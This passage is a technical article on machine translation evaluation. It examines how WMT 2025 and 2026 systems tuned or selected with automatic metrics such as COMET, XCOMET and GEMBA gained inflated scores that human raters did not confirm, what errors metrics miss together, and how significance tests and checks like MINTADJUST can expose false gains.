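| English–Korean (MQM) | 1–3 | 2.5 | 1–3 | 2.7 |
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 1–4 | 79.4 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 1 | 83.4 |
| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 1 | 88.7 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 2–3 | 91.8 | 1–2 | 92.9 |
| English–Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 6–11 | 83.8 |
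| English–Serbian | 2–4 | 92.2 | 1 | 94.2 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 3–7 | 6.1 | 2 | 4.4 |
| English–Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | 1–3 | 90.3 |
| Czech–German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 1 | 90.7 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 2 | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 2 | 78.8 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 2–4 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 4 | 60.6 |

Gemini was the best system overall, ahead of or level with every other machine translation system in 14 of the 16 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead on automatic metrics may come from its training. Its developers trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, using two rewards: a larger version of XCOMET, and GEMBA running on DeepSeek-V3.

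None of AutoRank's scorers was clearly independent of these rewards. XCOMET and GEMBA were closely related to them, and CometKiwi is related to XCOMET. MetricX was the most distant of the five, but it was also trained on WMT ratings. The organisers saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose outputs.

AutoRank's first place for Shy-hunyuan-MT was wrong for most languages, but the model was still very good. The raters usually placed it between second and fifth, often close behind much larger models. Among systems that met the competition's limits for small, open models, it was the best in ten language pairs. AutoRank would therefore have helped a researcher find a strong small model, but a claim based on it that this model beat Gemini would usually have been wrong.

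Egyptian Arabic was the exception. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the highest score on XCOMET and MetricX and tied with one other system for the highest on CometKiwi, but the raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100. The organisers report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task required.

The two judges did better. GPT-4.1 gave its highest scores to Gemini, Claude 4, DeepSeek-V3, Command A and itself, the same five machine systems that people rated highest. But it greatly understated the differences between systems. It gave DeepSeek-V3 75.7 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, while the human scores were 56.8 and 3.2. Because these gaps were so small, Shy-hunyuan-MT would still have ranked ahead of Gemini if the two judges had received half the total weight.

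### One model before and after further training

Comparing Shy-hunyuan-MT with Gemini doesn't isolate the effect of metrics, because the two models differ in size, training data and much else. Command A allows a closer comparison. The organisers entered the ordinary model, and a team entered CommandA-WMT, which was trained further with preference optimisation and also used MBR decoding and reasoning. The table covers the seven language pairs for which AutoRank used all five scorers and people rated both versions. A lower AutoRank is better.

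| Language pair | AutoRank, before → after | Human score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 → 2.9 | 4.7 → 4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

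AutoRank improved in every pair. Human ratings clearly rose in the first three, did not clearly change for Italian and Korean, and clearly fell for German and Arabic. The human rating for Arabic fell by more than half, making this one of the most serious false passes in the competition.

In the preliminary ranking, all five scores rose for English–Czech, and so did the human rating. For Egyptian Arabic, four of the five rose, including the one from the judge that runs on Command A, but the GPT-4.1 judge gave the new version a lower score (75.4, down from 80.0). A majority vote would have accepted this change, which made the translations much worse, while a rule requiring all five scores to rise would have rejected it. Two cases are too few to show that the stricter rule generally works better.

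The further training may have moved the model from Egyptian towards standard Arabic, since three of the scorers plainly favoured systems that people rated very low. This is a guess, because the findings don't break down the errors. Standard Arabic was also a common fault among systems without such training. The raters gave 2.0 to AyaExpanse-8B, a small general model that the organisers ran as released.

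GemTrans, built from Gemma 3 27B with reinforcement learning, shows a milder version of the pattern. Its AutoRank was better than the original Gemma's in all five language pairs where people rated both, but the raters clearly preferred it only in English–Estonian and found no clear difference in the other four.

### Bhojpuri and Maasai

The organisers ranked systems by chrF++ alone for Bhojpuri, spoken mainly in India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Nobody had established whether the learned metrics worked for these languages, and agreement among the metrics was unusually low.

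Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics in 15 of the 16 pairs, all except Bhojpuri. There its chrF++ score of 28.8 put it 21st of 35 systems, far behind Gemini's 40.6. Bhojpuri was scored with a surface metric instead of the learned metrics the system was trained to score well on, which might explain the lost lead, but the raters also placed it last of the systems they saw, with 1.7 points.

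The results for Maasai don't fit that explanation. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on chrF++, which nobody reports using in its training, but the raters placed it sixth and Gemini first. These ratings are hard to interpret because Gemini scored only 9.8 out of 100, the professional human translation scored 9.6, and the annotators' scores on a shared set of passages had a correlation of 0.17. Many systems had written Swahili instead of Maasai. The two languages are unrelated, though many Maasai people speak both.

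Weak language coverage explains the Bhojpuri result at least as well. The organisers list Bhojpuri as a language that Shy-hunyuan-MT supports, but a small model may still write it badly, and if so, any reasonable metric would rank it low. Testing for metric bias would require comparing the human ranking with the five usual scorers' results for Bhojpuri, but the published ranking includes only chrF++.

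chrF++ did well at the top of the Bhojpuri list, where its three best systems were also the raters' three best. Lower down it was less reliable. A system called IRB-MT scored 28.9, almost the same as Shy-hunyuan-MT, but people gave it 59.6 points.

Language coverage can affect the scorers as well as the systems. Command A's developers had not optimised it for Icelandic or Estonian. As a judge, it rated the Icelandic human translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, while human raters put that translation alone in first place, about 10 points above Gemini. Apart from Arabic and Bhojpuri, Shy-hunyuan-MT fell furthest behind Gemini in Icelandic and Estonian. Some of the gap between AutoRank and the human raters in these two languages may therefore be unrelated to how Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained.

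### What the competitions can't separate

To measure the effect of metric training, researchers would need people to rate two versions of Shy-hunyuan-MT that differ only in whether XCOMET and GEMBA served as rewards, but the competition had no such pair. Even the two versions of Command A differ in both their prompts and their use of reasoning, so comparing them can't show which change helped in Czech or hurt in Arabic.

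The number of language pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Chance can't explain why one system came first in 14 pairs, but every result involves the same system and the same five scorers, so a single shared bias could have produced the lead in all of them.

The human ratings also contain errors. On the passages that every annotator rated, the annotators' scores correlated at 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but at only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. The low ratings for Shy-hunyuan-MT's Arabic are therefore much more reliable than its lead over Gemini in English–Chinese.

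The organisers also used AutoRank to decide which systems people would rate. For each language pair, they took the eight highest-ranked small, open systems, then filled the list to about 18 with the highest-ranked of the rest. The remaining systems, usually about 20, kept their automatic rank as the official result. This procedure can expose false passes because people check the top systems, but it hides many false alarms because people may never rate a good system with low automatic scores.

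### Changes in 2026

The organisers changed this procedure the next year. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced in March 2026 that people would rate every system and that automatic metrics would no longer be used to reduce the number of systems. The task description (WMT, 2026) allowed two exceptions: obviously broken systems and, if there were extremely many entries, the weakest of those outside the category for small, open models. It also said that raters would compare translations directly, using a new method, and that the organisers would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

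One competition entry directly tested automatic selection. Ten of the 2026 language pairs had no human reference, which BLEU, chrF and BLEURT need to score a translation. Kanojia and colleagues built substitute references by having seven models translate each document, using several prompts for some of the models. For the version they entered, they chose among the candidates mainly by MetricX score, with a penalty for text in the wrong language.

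MetricX-based selection used translations from TranslateGemma, an open translation model, for 809 of the 3,277 documents, more than from either GPT-5.5 (764) or Gemini 3.1 Pro (673). In the human evaluation, the entry matched the strongest systems where the selected translation came from one of the leading models, but scored up to 17 ESA points lower where it did not. Selection by metric in 2026 could still miss a better translation, although people did not rate all the rejected candidates.

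LLM judges matched the human ranking of systems best in 2026. The leading judges had a soft pairwise accuracy of about 0.92, compared with 0.890 for chrF and 0.862 for COMET-22, according to figures Tencent quotes from that year's metrics task.

Teams have begun to optimise for LLM judges too. Wu and colleagues generated several candidate translations of each passage, had language models compare them in pairs, and submitted the overall winner. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) reports results from an LLM judge because human ratings were not yet available. If more teams select outputs this way, judges will lose the independence that helped GPT-4.1 detect the problem in Egyptian Arabic.

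## Errors that several metrics miss together

In the 2025 competition, five metrics gave high scores to translations that people rejected, but a ranking of whole systems can't show which errors the metrics missed. Researchers can find out by adding one error to a good translation and scoring both versions. A metric that detects that kind of error will give the changed version a lower score. If several metrics miss the same error, reporting all of them gives no protection against it.

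### One planted error at a time

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built *DEMETR*, a test set of about 31,000 planted errors. They took 100 sentences from each of ten languages, translated them into English, mostly with Google Translate, and corrected the serious mistakes. They then altered the translations in 35 ways and graded each change by severity. A misspelling is minor, and translating "church" as "building" is major. Critical errors give the reader false information, as when "relieve the pain" becomes "relieve the pleasure".

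Across 14 metrics, the neural ones scored the altered version lower far more reliably than the surface ones did. As the vaccine example showed, BLEU doesn't measure how much a mismatch changes the meaning. If a planted error replaces a word that already differed from the reference, the BLEU score usually doesn't change.

The neural metrics were weak on different errors. BERTScore was very sensitive to untranslated words but not to a wrong gender. COMET was much more sensitive to a repeated word than to a wrong verb aspect, such as "was reading" for "read". COMET-QE was more sensitive to misspellings than to a replaced name or a translation of an unrelated sentence. For one reversed meaning, the BLEURT and BERTScore scores fell but the COMET-QE score did not, so using a second metric alongside COMET-QE would have helped.

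Such a test is fairly easy to pass, because the two versions differ in only one respect. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so the size of the penalty matters too. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this with 100 sampled translations of each sentence, in both directions between English and German. They used each utility metric to choose one translation, then checked its numbers and names. In one case, the source gives 1970 as the year a musician left a band, but the translation chosen with COMET gives 1980.

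| Output | Wrong numbers, both directions | Number match, English–German | Name match, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | not counted | 95.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | not counted | 95.7 | 70.0 |
| Chosen with BLEU | 4.4% | 91.4 | 62.5 |
| Chosen with chrF++ | 4.6% | 93.4 | 62.4 |
| Chosen with COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 89.1 | 54.2 |
| Chosen with COMET, 2021 MQM version | 16.6% | 77.1 | 53.3 |

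The first column comes from a manual check. A program calculated the other two, which combine precision and recall, by comparing numbers with the source and names with the reference. It counted some valid changes, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", as mismatches.

The later version of COMET led to more than twice as many wrong numbers, even though its developers had trained it on the more careful MQM ratings. An earlier WMT test had found that COMET usually scored a correct human translation higher than one with swapped numbers. Both results can be true if COMET lowers the score for a wrong number, but by less than it does for harmless differences between candidates. Retraining the 2020 version on artificial errors raised the name match from 54.2 to 60.5, but the number match only from 89.1 to 90.2.

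Beam search produced few wrong numbers to begin with, so this weakness does the most harm when developers use COMET to choose translations or train systems. Amrhein and Sennrich tested older versions of COMET, but a newer metric, MetricX, showed a similar pattern in 2024. Using it to choose among Gemini's translations increased the number of accuracy errors.

### Empty output, wrong languages and old software

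Some errors are so severe that people rarely think to plant them in a test. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave COMET-22 empty lines, unrelated sentences and translations into the wrong language. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 100, against Russian and Chinese references.

| Output | Russian reference | Chinese reference |
|---|---|---|
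| Translation in the right language | 85.3 | 86.2 |
| Translation in Ukrainian | 79.7 | 64.4 |
| Unrelated text in the right language | 46.3 | 43.5 |
| Nothing | 31.6 | 39.1 |

An empty line should score zero. With CometKiwi, 8 of 550 real German–English translations scored below an empty line for the same source.

The Ukrainian result is more dangerous because an average can mask it. If a system answered in Ukrainian instead of Russian on 5% of passages, its COMET score would fall by only about 0.3 points, which a small improvement elsewhere would offset. BLEU would lose most of its matches in those passages. ACES, another set of planted errors from 2022, had already suggested that COMET does not reliably penalise the wrong language.

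COMET scores also depend on the software version. With an outdated version of the package, the same English–Chinese translations scored 91.1 instead of 86.2, while an English–German score fell from 83.7 to 79.6. Both differences are larger than the 0.94-point lead that, among ordinary systems, is enough for 90% agreement with human raters. A team that compares its own score with one copied from an older paper could therefore report a large gain that doesn't exist.

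Running COMET at 8-bit precision to save time raised another English–Chinese average from 84.2 to 88.1, but cut how often COMET agreed with human raters on which of two systems was better from 93.3% to 60.8%. To make such differences visible, Zouhar and colleagues released sacreCOMET, which records COMET's version and settings much as SacreBLEU does for BLEU.

### Challenge sets at WMT

WMT invites researchers to submit test sets designed to make metrics fail, and Lavie and colleagues summarise the four from 2025. One of them, CoDrift, contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi, MetricX and Remedy often gave these translations high scores, so a team that checked a CometKiwi gain against MetricX and Remedy could miss the fault completely. BLEU would probably fall, because the reference contains none of the irrelevant text.

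GAMBIT+ tests metrics for gender bias in 33 language pairs. Each source text mentions an occupation without giving the person's gender, and has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise the same. A fair metric would score both about equally. Every metric in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference between the two scores. The average gap was under 4% for some variants of COMET and over 70% for another. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, though often not for nursing or cleaning. A system that switched to masculine forms could therefore score higher on several metrics without translating any better.

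The set by Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) covers empty strings, mixed languages and low-quality output, and some metrics again gave them unexpected scores. The fourth set, SSA-MTE, covers African languages.

Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could find the catastrophic translations in the main competition, those that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They picked the cut-off that worked best for each metric. The figures combine precision and recall, so a metric would score 100% if it found every catastrophic translation with no false alarms.

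| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 as a judge | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Sentinel-src | 76% | 18% | 8% |

On Arabic, the other metrics scored little better than Sentinel-src (last row), which reached 76% without access to the translation. Catastrophic translations were probably common enough that flagging every translation would work fairly well.

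Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. BLEU and chrF did very badly at catching this, which is surprising because Latin text shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference. Surface metrics are usually good at detecting text in the wrong language, but this result suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on them alone.

### References in translated-sounding language

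BLEU, chrF, BLEURT and COMET normally use the same reference translation. Human translators tend to follow the structure of the source and choose common wordings, a style known as translationese. A system that produces more natural text differs more from such a reference, so its score may fall on every metric that rewards closeness to it.

In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by developing two versions of one English–German system. They made design choices for one version using BLEU with standard references, and for the other using BLEU with references that linguists had reworded as much as possible. Professional linguists then rated the quality of the translations from 0 to 6 and judged which version's output was more fluent.

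| Measure | Developed with standard references | Developed with reworded references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, reworded references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human quality rating | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

People clearly preferred the system that scored 5.2 BLEU points lower. BLEU with reworded references ranked the systems correctly, so the references caused much of the error, not the word counting. Few words match in the second row, so its scores are low and a difference of 0.3 is more meaningful than it looks.

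Back-translation, one of the design choices, shows how far the reference's style can decide the result. Developers machine-translate real German text into English and train on the pairs. This raised BLEU from 35.6 to 43.1 on test sentences originally written in German. On sentences whose German reference was a translation from English, BLEU fell from 42.3 to 39.4. With reworded references for those same sentences, BLEU rose from 12.6 to 13.1.

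Freitag and colleagues report only BLEU, so the size of the effect on BLEURT or COMET is unknown. A neural metric can give a high score to some reworded translations. But metrics that share one reference can agree and still all be wrong because of that reference.

### Shared ratings and the sentinel metrics

The WMT ratings used to train BLEURT, COMET and MetricX contain patterns unrelated to the quality of individual translations. The average Direct Assessment score in WMT data ranges from 51 for German–Czech to 91 for Hindi–Bengali. A network can reduce its prediction error by learning the average for each language pair.

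Zouhar and colleagues confirmed this by retraining COMET without the lowest quarter of its English–German ratings, which raised the average score for the same German translations from 77.0 to 79.0. Removing the lowest quarter of the English–Chinese ratings instead raised the Chinese average from 77.0 to 78.9, and the German average to 78.3, although the German ratings had not changed. A constant shift cancels out when two systems translate the same test set, but a learned preference for some feature of the output, such as its style, still affects the comparison.

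Perrella and colleagues introduced a way to look for such shortcuts in 2024. Their sentinel metrics are networks trained on WMT ratings without most of the information needed to judge a translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes one that reads only the source, one that reads only the output and one that reads only the reference. None can check whether the output translates the source, so a sound test of metrics should rank all three near the bottom.

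*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* ranked metrics from WMT by four measures of agreement with human ratings on single passages. A sentinel metric that sees only the translation came between 6th and 16th. Another that sees only the source came 25th by three measures but 13th by the fourth. Because the source-only metric gives every translation of a passage the same score, it can succeed only when the measure compares translations of different passages. It can do this by learning to recognise hard passages, which tend to get worse translations. At segment level, WMT now compares only translations of the same passage, as Perrella and colleagues recommended.

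That change removes the source-only shortcut from the test but leaves the output-only one. Clumsy text is often also inaccurate, so a network can predict ratings fairly well from the output's style. In the 2025 results of Lavie and colleagues, the output-only sentinel averaged 0.533 over system and segment level, while CometKiwi, which also takes the source as input, averaged 0.505. Having the source gave CometKiwi no visible advantage, though this doesn't prove that it makes no use of the source.

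Tuned systems don't explain the result either. Among systems unlikely to have been tuned to metrics, the sentinel led CometKiwi at system level by 0.684 to 0.551. If two trained metrics both depend heavily on how fluent the output is, their agreement is weak evidence of the output's accuracy.

### Languages and subjects outside the training data

Trained metrics have little data to learn from in languages with few human ratings. SSA-MTE contains nearly 13,000 human adequacy scores for 11 language pairs, most of them involving languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Most metrics correlated with these scores at below 0.4, and at about 0.1 for Portuguese–Emakhuwa. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, one of the strongest trained metrics, so adding MetricX-25 to chrF improves accuracy less here than it does for German.

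Metrics have subtler problems with unfamiliar subjects. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) tested metrics on planted errors that scholars of the language care about. Neural metrics again beat surface metrics by a wide margin, but they were least reliable on fine distinctions of meaning, which matter most to scholars and seldom appear in ordinary test sets.

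Kanojia and colleagues found one such shared error by accident while building their substitute references for WMT's 2026 test set. An early version of their method ranked each document's candidate translations by MetricX and by CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank. A language identification program then flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms where the program mistook Indonesian for Malay.

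| Target language | Documents | Flagged as wrong language | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | Ukrainian |
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | Russian |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | Russian |

These languages all have a neighbour with far more training data, though they don't all resemble their substitutes. Kazakh is a Turkic language, and Armenian has its own alphabet. XCOMET, the third metric in the study, did not detect the problem either.

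Comparing the top three candidates with one another using COMET still left 87 documents flagged, partly because several candidates in the same wrong language scored well against each other. Adding a penalty based on the language identification program left none flagged. In the Kazakh case, three neural metrics gave high scores to fluent Russian, and a simple program that does not measure translation quality detected the error.

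### Passages scored without their document

Most metrics score one passage at a time, while human raters can usually see the rest of the document. Suppose an English text mentions a bottle and the next passage is "It was empty." The German should be "Sie war leer", because "Flasche" is feminine. A QE metric that receives only the second passage cannot detect that "Es war leer" is wrong. A metric with a reference may detect the error, since the translator who wrote the reference knew about the bottle.

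The evidence for how much this matters is indirect. Raters in the WMT (2026) evaluation saw the document context and three systems' outputs at once, and for transcripts of speech they also had the video. Kanojia and colleagues had scored those transcripts one utterance at a time, with about eight utterances to a document.

The entry fell short by up to 17 points where their method kept a translation from one of the specialised open models, and this shortfall grew to 24 points on speech. The missing context may explain the larger gap, but speech is also unlike most of the metrics' training data, and nobody has separated the two possible causes.

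### Pseudo-references

WMT announced that any references supplied for the 2026 metrics task would be machine translations that either people had edited or a program had selected and reviewed. The second kind are called pseudo-references. They save the cost of translating from scratch, but they change what a reference-based metric measures.

The pseudo-references worked well for ranking systems in the one direct comparison. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF against each kind of reference, using 1,363 passages that also had a fresh human translation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the match with the human ranking was 0.83 using pseudo-references and 0.82 using human references. The researchers tested only chrF, and only in language pairs with some human-made reference, so the pairs that depend most on pseudo-references remain untested.

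The scores of individual systems are less reliable. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score, 64.0, but came eighth in the human ratings. It had written 23% of the pseudo-references. A system whose output becomes the reference gains matches by repeating its usual wording, and an edited reference probably raises the score of the system whose draft the editor started from.

Pseudo-references also weaken the reason for reporting BLEU or chrF beside a neural metric. MetricX guided the selection, so if it gives a mistranslation the best score, that mistranslation becomes the reference, and BLEU, chrF and BLEURT then give higher scores to systems that make the same mistake. In the error model, MetricX's errors become part of the error these metrics share. Kanojia and colleagues recorded which model produced each reference, so researchers can at least leave out references produced by the system under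 test.

### Which check finds which error

The table sorts the errors by the cheapest check that is likely to expose them.

| Check | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| A metric from a second family | Universal translations that exploit BLEURT; empty output; text in a distant language; fluent text that drifts off the subject; a wrong COMET version or precision |
| A test aimed at one kind of error | Wrong numbers and names; a closely related language; the wrong script; preference for one gender; scores that depend only on the source or only on the output |
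| A human reader | Natural wording that the reference lacks; the wrong dialect; fine distinctions of meaning; a text that fails in its setting |

Wrong numbers need a separate test because changing 1970 to 1980 in a translation barely changes its chrF score. A short program finds these errors by comparing the numbers in the source and the output.

The distinction between the last two rows is changing as LLM judges take over some of the reading. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) used a language model to check translated conversations against a list of specific requirements, then compared the results with scores from CometKiwi and three other metrics. Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations in each metric's top quarter, 10% to 12% met no more than 60% of the requirements. Of those in the bottom quarter, 62% to 70% met at least 90% of the requirements. The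 metrics agreed least with the checklist results for the most capable translation systems. However, people may not agree with all of the language model's verdicts.

Strong systems also make fewer errors for metrics to detect. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, describes a human evaluation in which WMT's 2024 test set was nearly solved for widely used languages. It warns that on such texts, differences in XCOMET scores reflect the metric's bias toward certain words more than actual errors. Other metrics trained on the same ratings may have similar biases, so several could show a gain on this test set when readers would find almost nothing to correct in either translation.

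## Ways to make the check stronger

Some of the most useful improvements take almost no work, because they only change what a team decides and reports. The team should declare every metric that influenced the system, including any used to filter training data, provide a reward, pick outputs or choose between variants. Readers can then discount those metrics and closely related ones. Tan and colleagues followed this practice with CometKiwi.

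The team should also name its held-out metrics before it sees any scores. Suppose five independent metrics each rise for 20% of false gains. If the team commits to two of them in advance, both rise for only 4% of false gains. If it computes all five and reports any two that rose, 26% of false gains pass the check. Publishing every score, including those that fell, lets readers notice this kind of selection.

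At least one held-out metric should come from a family that was not used to build the system. BLEU and chrF are too similar for one to serve as a check on the other. Pombal and colleagues found that BLEU and chrF scores had a correlation of 0.94 on English–Chinese passages, compared with 0.67 for COMET and chrF. By the formula given earlier, two metrics with independent errors would correlate at 0.94 only if quality varied about 15 times as much as the errors, which is implausible for surface metrics.

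The scores also have to be comparable. Marie and colleagues proposed four rules: don't rely on BLEU alone, test for significance, don't compare copied scores, and give the systems the same training and test data. Nearly 40% of the papers they surveyed from 2019 and 2020 compared their scores with copied ones. Copied scores may reflect different text preparation or training data. In one of their tests, dropping training pairs with sentences over 60 tokens, instead of over 120, lowered BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6. A significance test also needs the translations themselves, so it can't be run with only a copied score.

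### Testing whether a gain could be chance

A test set is only a sample of the text that a system might translate, so a small gain may depend on which passages happened to be in it. For a score that averages passage scores, a standard formula gives the uncertainty. BLEU pools its counts, so the formula doesn't apply. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, proposed paired bootstrap resampling instead:

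1. Have both systems translate the same n passages.
2. Draw n passages at random from this set, returning each one after drawing it. Some passages will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Score both systems on the drawn passages and note which is ahead.
4. Repeat the draw and the scoring, usually 1,000 times.
5. If one system is ahead in at least 95% of the draws, treat its lead as significant.

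Both systems get the same passages in every draw, so an unusually hard draw lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap.

Koehn tested the method on systems that translated Spanish and Danish versions of the same text into English. The Spanish system led by 2.0 BLEU points on 30,000 sentences, and its lead was significant by this method on 65 of 100 test sets of 300 sentences each. Its BLEU score ranged from 21 to 37 on blocks of consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 when Koehn spread each sample across the whole text. Neighbouring sentences tend to be similarly hard, so a test set of 300 sentences from two or three documents contains less information than its size suggests.

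The size of a score gap doesn't determine whether it is statistically significant. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence of a system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, and BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. Paired bootstrap resampling found no significant difference from the original output, because about 37% of resamples leave out any given sentence, and in those resamples the two outputs were identical.

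A common alternative to bootstrap resampling is approximate randomization, the random-swapping test that soft pairwise accuracy also uses. *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2014) compared these two methods and a third on systems from WMT 2012. All three led to the same conclusions at the usual 5% threshold, so the choice of test matters little. SacreBLEU has offered both bootstrap resampling and approximate randomization since version 2.0, according to the blog post *Statistical significance testing* (2020).

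Conclusions based on BLEU matched those from human ratings for 53 of 66 Spanish–English system pairs but only 34 of 55 English–Spanish pairs, and Graham and colleagues could not distinguish the second result from coin tossing. A team should test each held-out metric and compare each gain with the size that people usually notice, although neither step reveals an error that the metrics share.

### Comparing the metrics passage by passage

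Average scores on two metrics can both rise even when the metrics disagree about most passages. The invented example below compares a new system with an old one on eight passages. The team used COMET to choose the new system's outputs and held out chrF.

| Passage | Change in COMET | Change in chrF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | +3 | −2 |
| 4 | +2 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | +8 |
| 6 | −1 | +5 |
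| 7 | +1 | +1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

A paper that reported only the averages would say that chrF confirmed the gain. To check this, the team can plot each passage as a point, with the change in COMET on one axis and the change in chrF on the other, and count the points in each quadrant:

| | chrF rises | chrF falls |
|---|---|---|
| COMET rises | 1 | 4 |
| COMET falls | 2 | 1 |

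The metrics agree on only two of the eight passages, and the chrF gain comes almost entirely from passages 5 and 6, where COMET fell. A significance test would also cast doubt on the gain. If the team averages passage scores and applies paired bootstrap resampling, the new system leads on chrF in about 77% of draws, because it nearly always scores lower than the old one when a draw includes neither passage 5 nor passage 6.

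Some disagreement between metrics is normal, so a count of disagreements needs a baseline. Pombal and colleagues took theirs from the switch to a larger model, which involved no metric. A team without a larger model could use any other change it made without consulting a metric. The team should also check whether the disagreements favour the metric it used, as they favoured COMET in Pombal and colleagues' study.

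The next step is to read the passages where the metrics disagree, ideally without knowing which system wrote which version. In the example, passages 5 and 6 might contain a long official name that the new system happens to word exactly as the reference does. Passages 1 to 4 might contain good paraphrases or invented details, and only reading them will show which. The reader should also look at some passages where both metrics rose, because errors the metrics share will be among them.

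### Correcting an inflated score

MINTADJUST, the correction method that Pombal and colleagues developed, uses the same passage-level relationships. It estimates the COMET score that a translation would ordinarily receive, given its scores on other metrics. It works as follows:

1. Choose the interfering metric, here COMET, and a set of other metrics. The main experiment used chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
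2. Collect translations from a system whose outputs COMET did not choose, and score each passage with all five metrics.
3. Train a model to predict the COMET score from the other four. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, in this case 1,000.
4. Apply the trained model to the affected system's translations and replace their COMET scores with the predictions. In the experiment, they did the same for every system in the comparison.
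5. Average the new scores and rank the systems as usual.

Suppose a selected translation scores 90 on COMET, but ordinary translations with the same scores on the other metrics average 87 on COMET. MINTADJUST replaces the 90 with about 87. Training its predictor needs no human ratings.

The test case was the Tower system from WMT 2024, which had used COMET to choose its outputs. The predictor learned from Tower's greedy translations. Metrics still had some influence on these, because Tower's developers had also used metrics to filter its training data. Pombal and colleagues then compared Tower with the other systems in 11 language pairs and measured soft pairwise accuracy against the human ratings. The right-hand column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

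| Score used for ranking | All comparisons with Tower | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

Across all comparisons, the correction made almost no difference. Accuracy rose in seven language pairs, but a fall from 0.814 to 0.715 for English–Ukrainian cancelled nearly all of the gain. The improvement among strong systems was also small, and well over half of it came from Japanese–Chinese, where accuracy rose from 0.22 to only 0.27. Each language pair had at most three strong systems to compare with Tower, so these figures are not precise.

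Replacing COMET with another neural metric didn't help either. MetricX and XCOMET were slightly less accurate than COMET, even though Tower's outputs had been selected using COMET. This also helps explain why MINTADJUST achieves so little. Three of its four inputs are neural metrics, and if selection with COMET inflates their scores too, the predicted COMET score will still be too high.

### Independence alone is not enough

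Surface metrics seem the obvious remedy, since they have the least in common with COMET. Pombal and colleagues tested this by varying the set of metrics given to MINTADJUST and to AutoRank, WMT's method of averaging several metrics. COMET was in none of the sets.

| Metrics in the set | AutoRank | MINTADJUST |
|---|---|---|
| Surface metrics only | 0.549 | 0.607 |
| QE metrics only | 0.820 | 0.820 |
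| Neural metrics only | 0.820 | 0.823 |
| Reference-based metrics, both surface and neural | 0.834 | 0.851 |

Surface metrics, the most independent family, were by far the worst on their own. They tend to give lower scores to outputs chosen with a neural metric, so relying on them produced false alarms about Tower, which was a strong system. The neural metrics were biased in Tower's favour, but this did less damage because Tower usually deserved to rank high. The result might have been reversed for a weak system that had used COMET in the same way.

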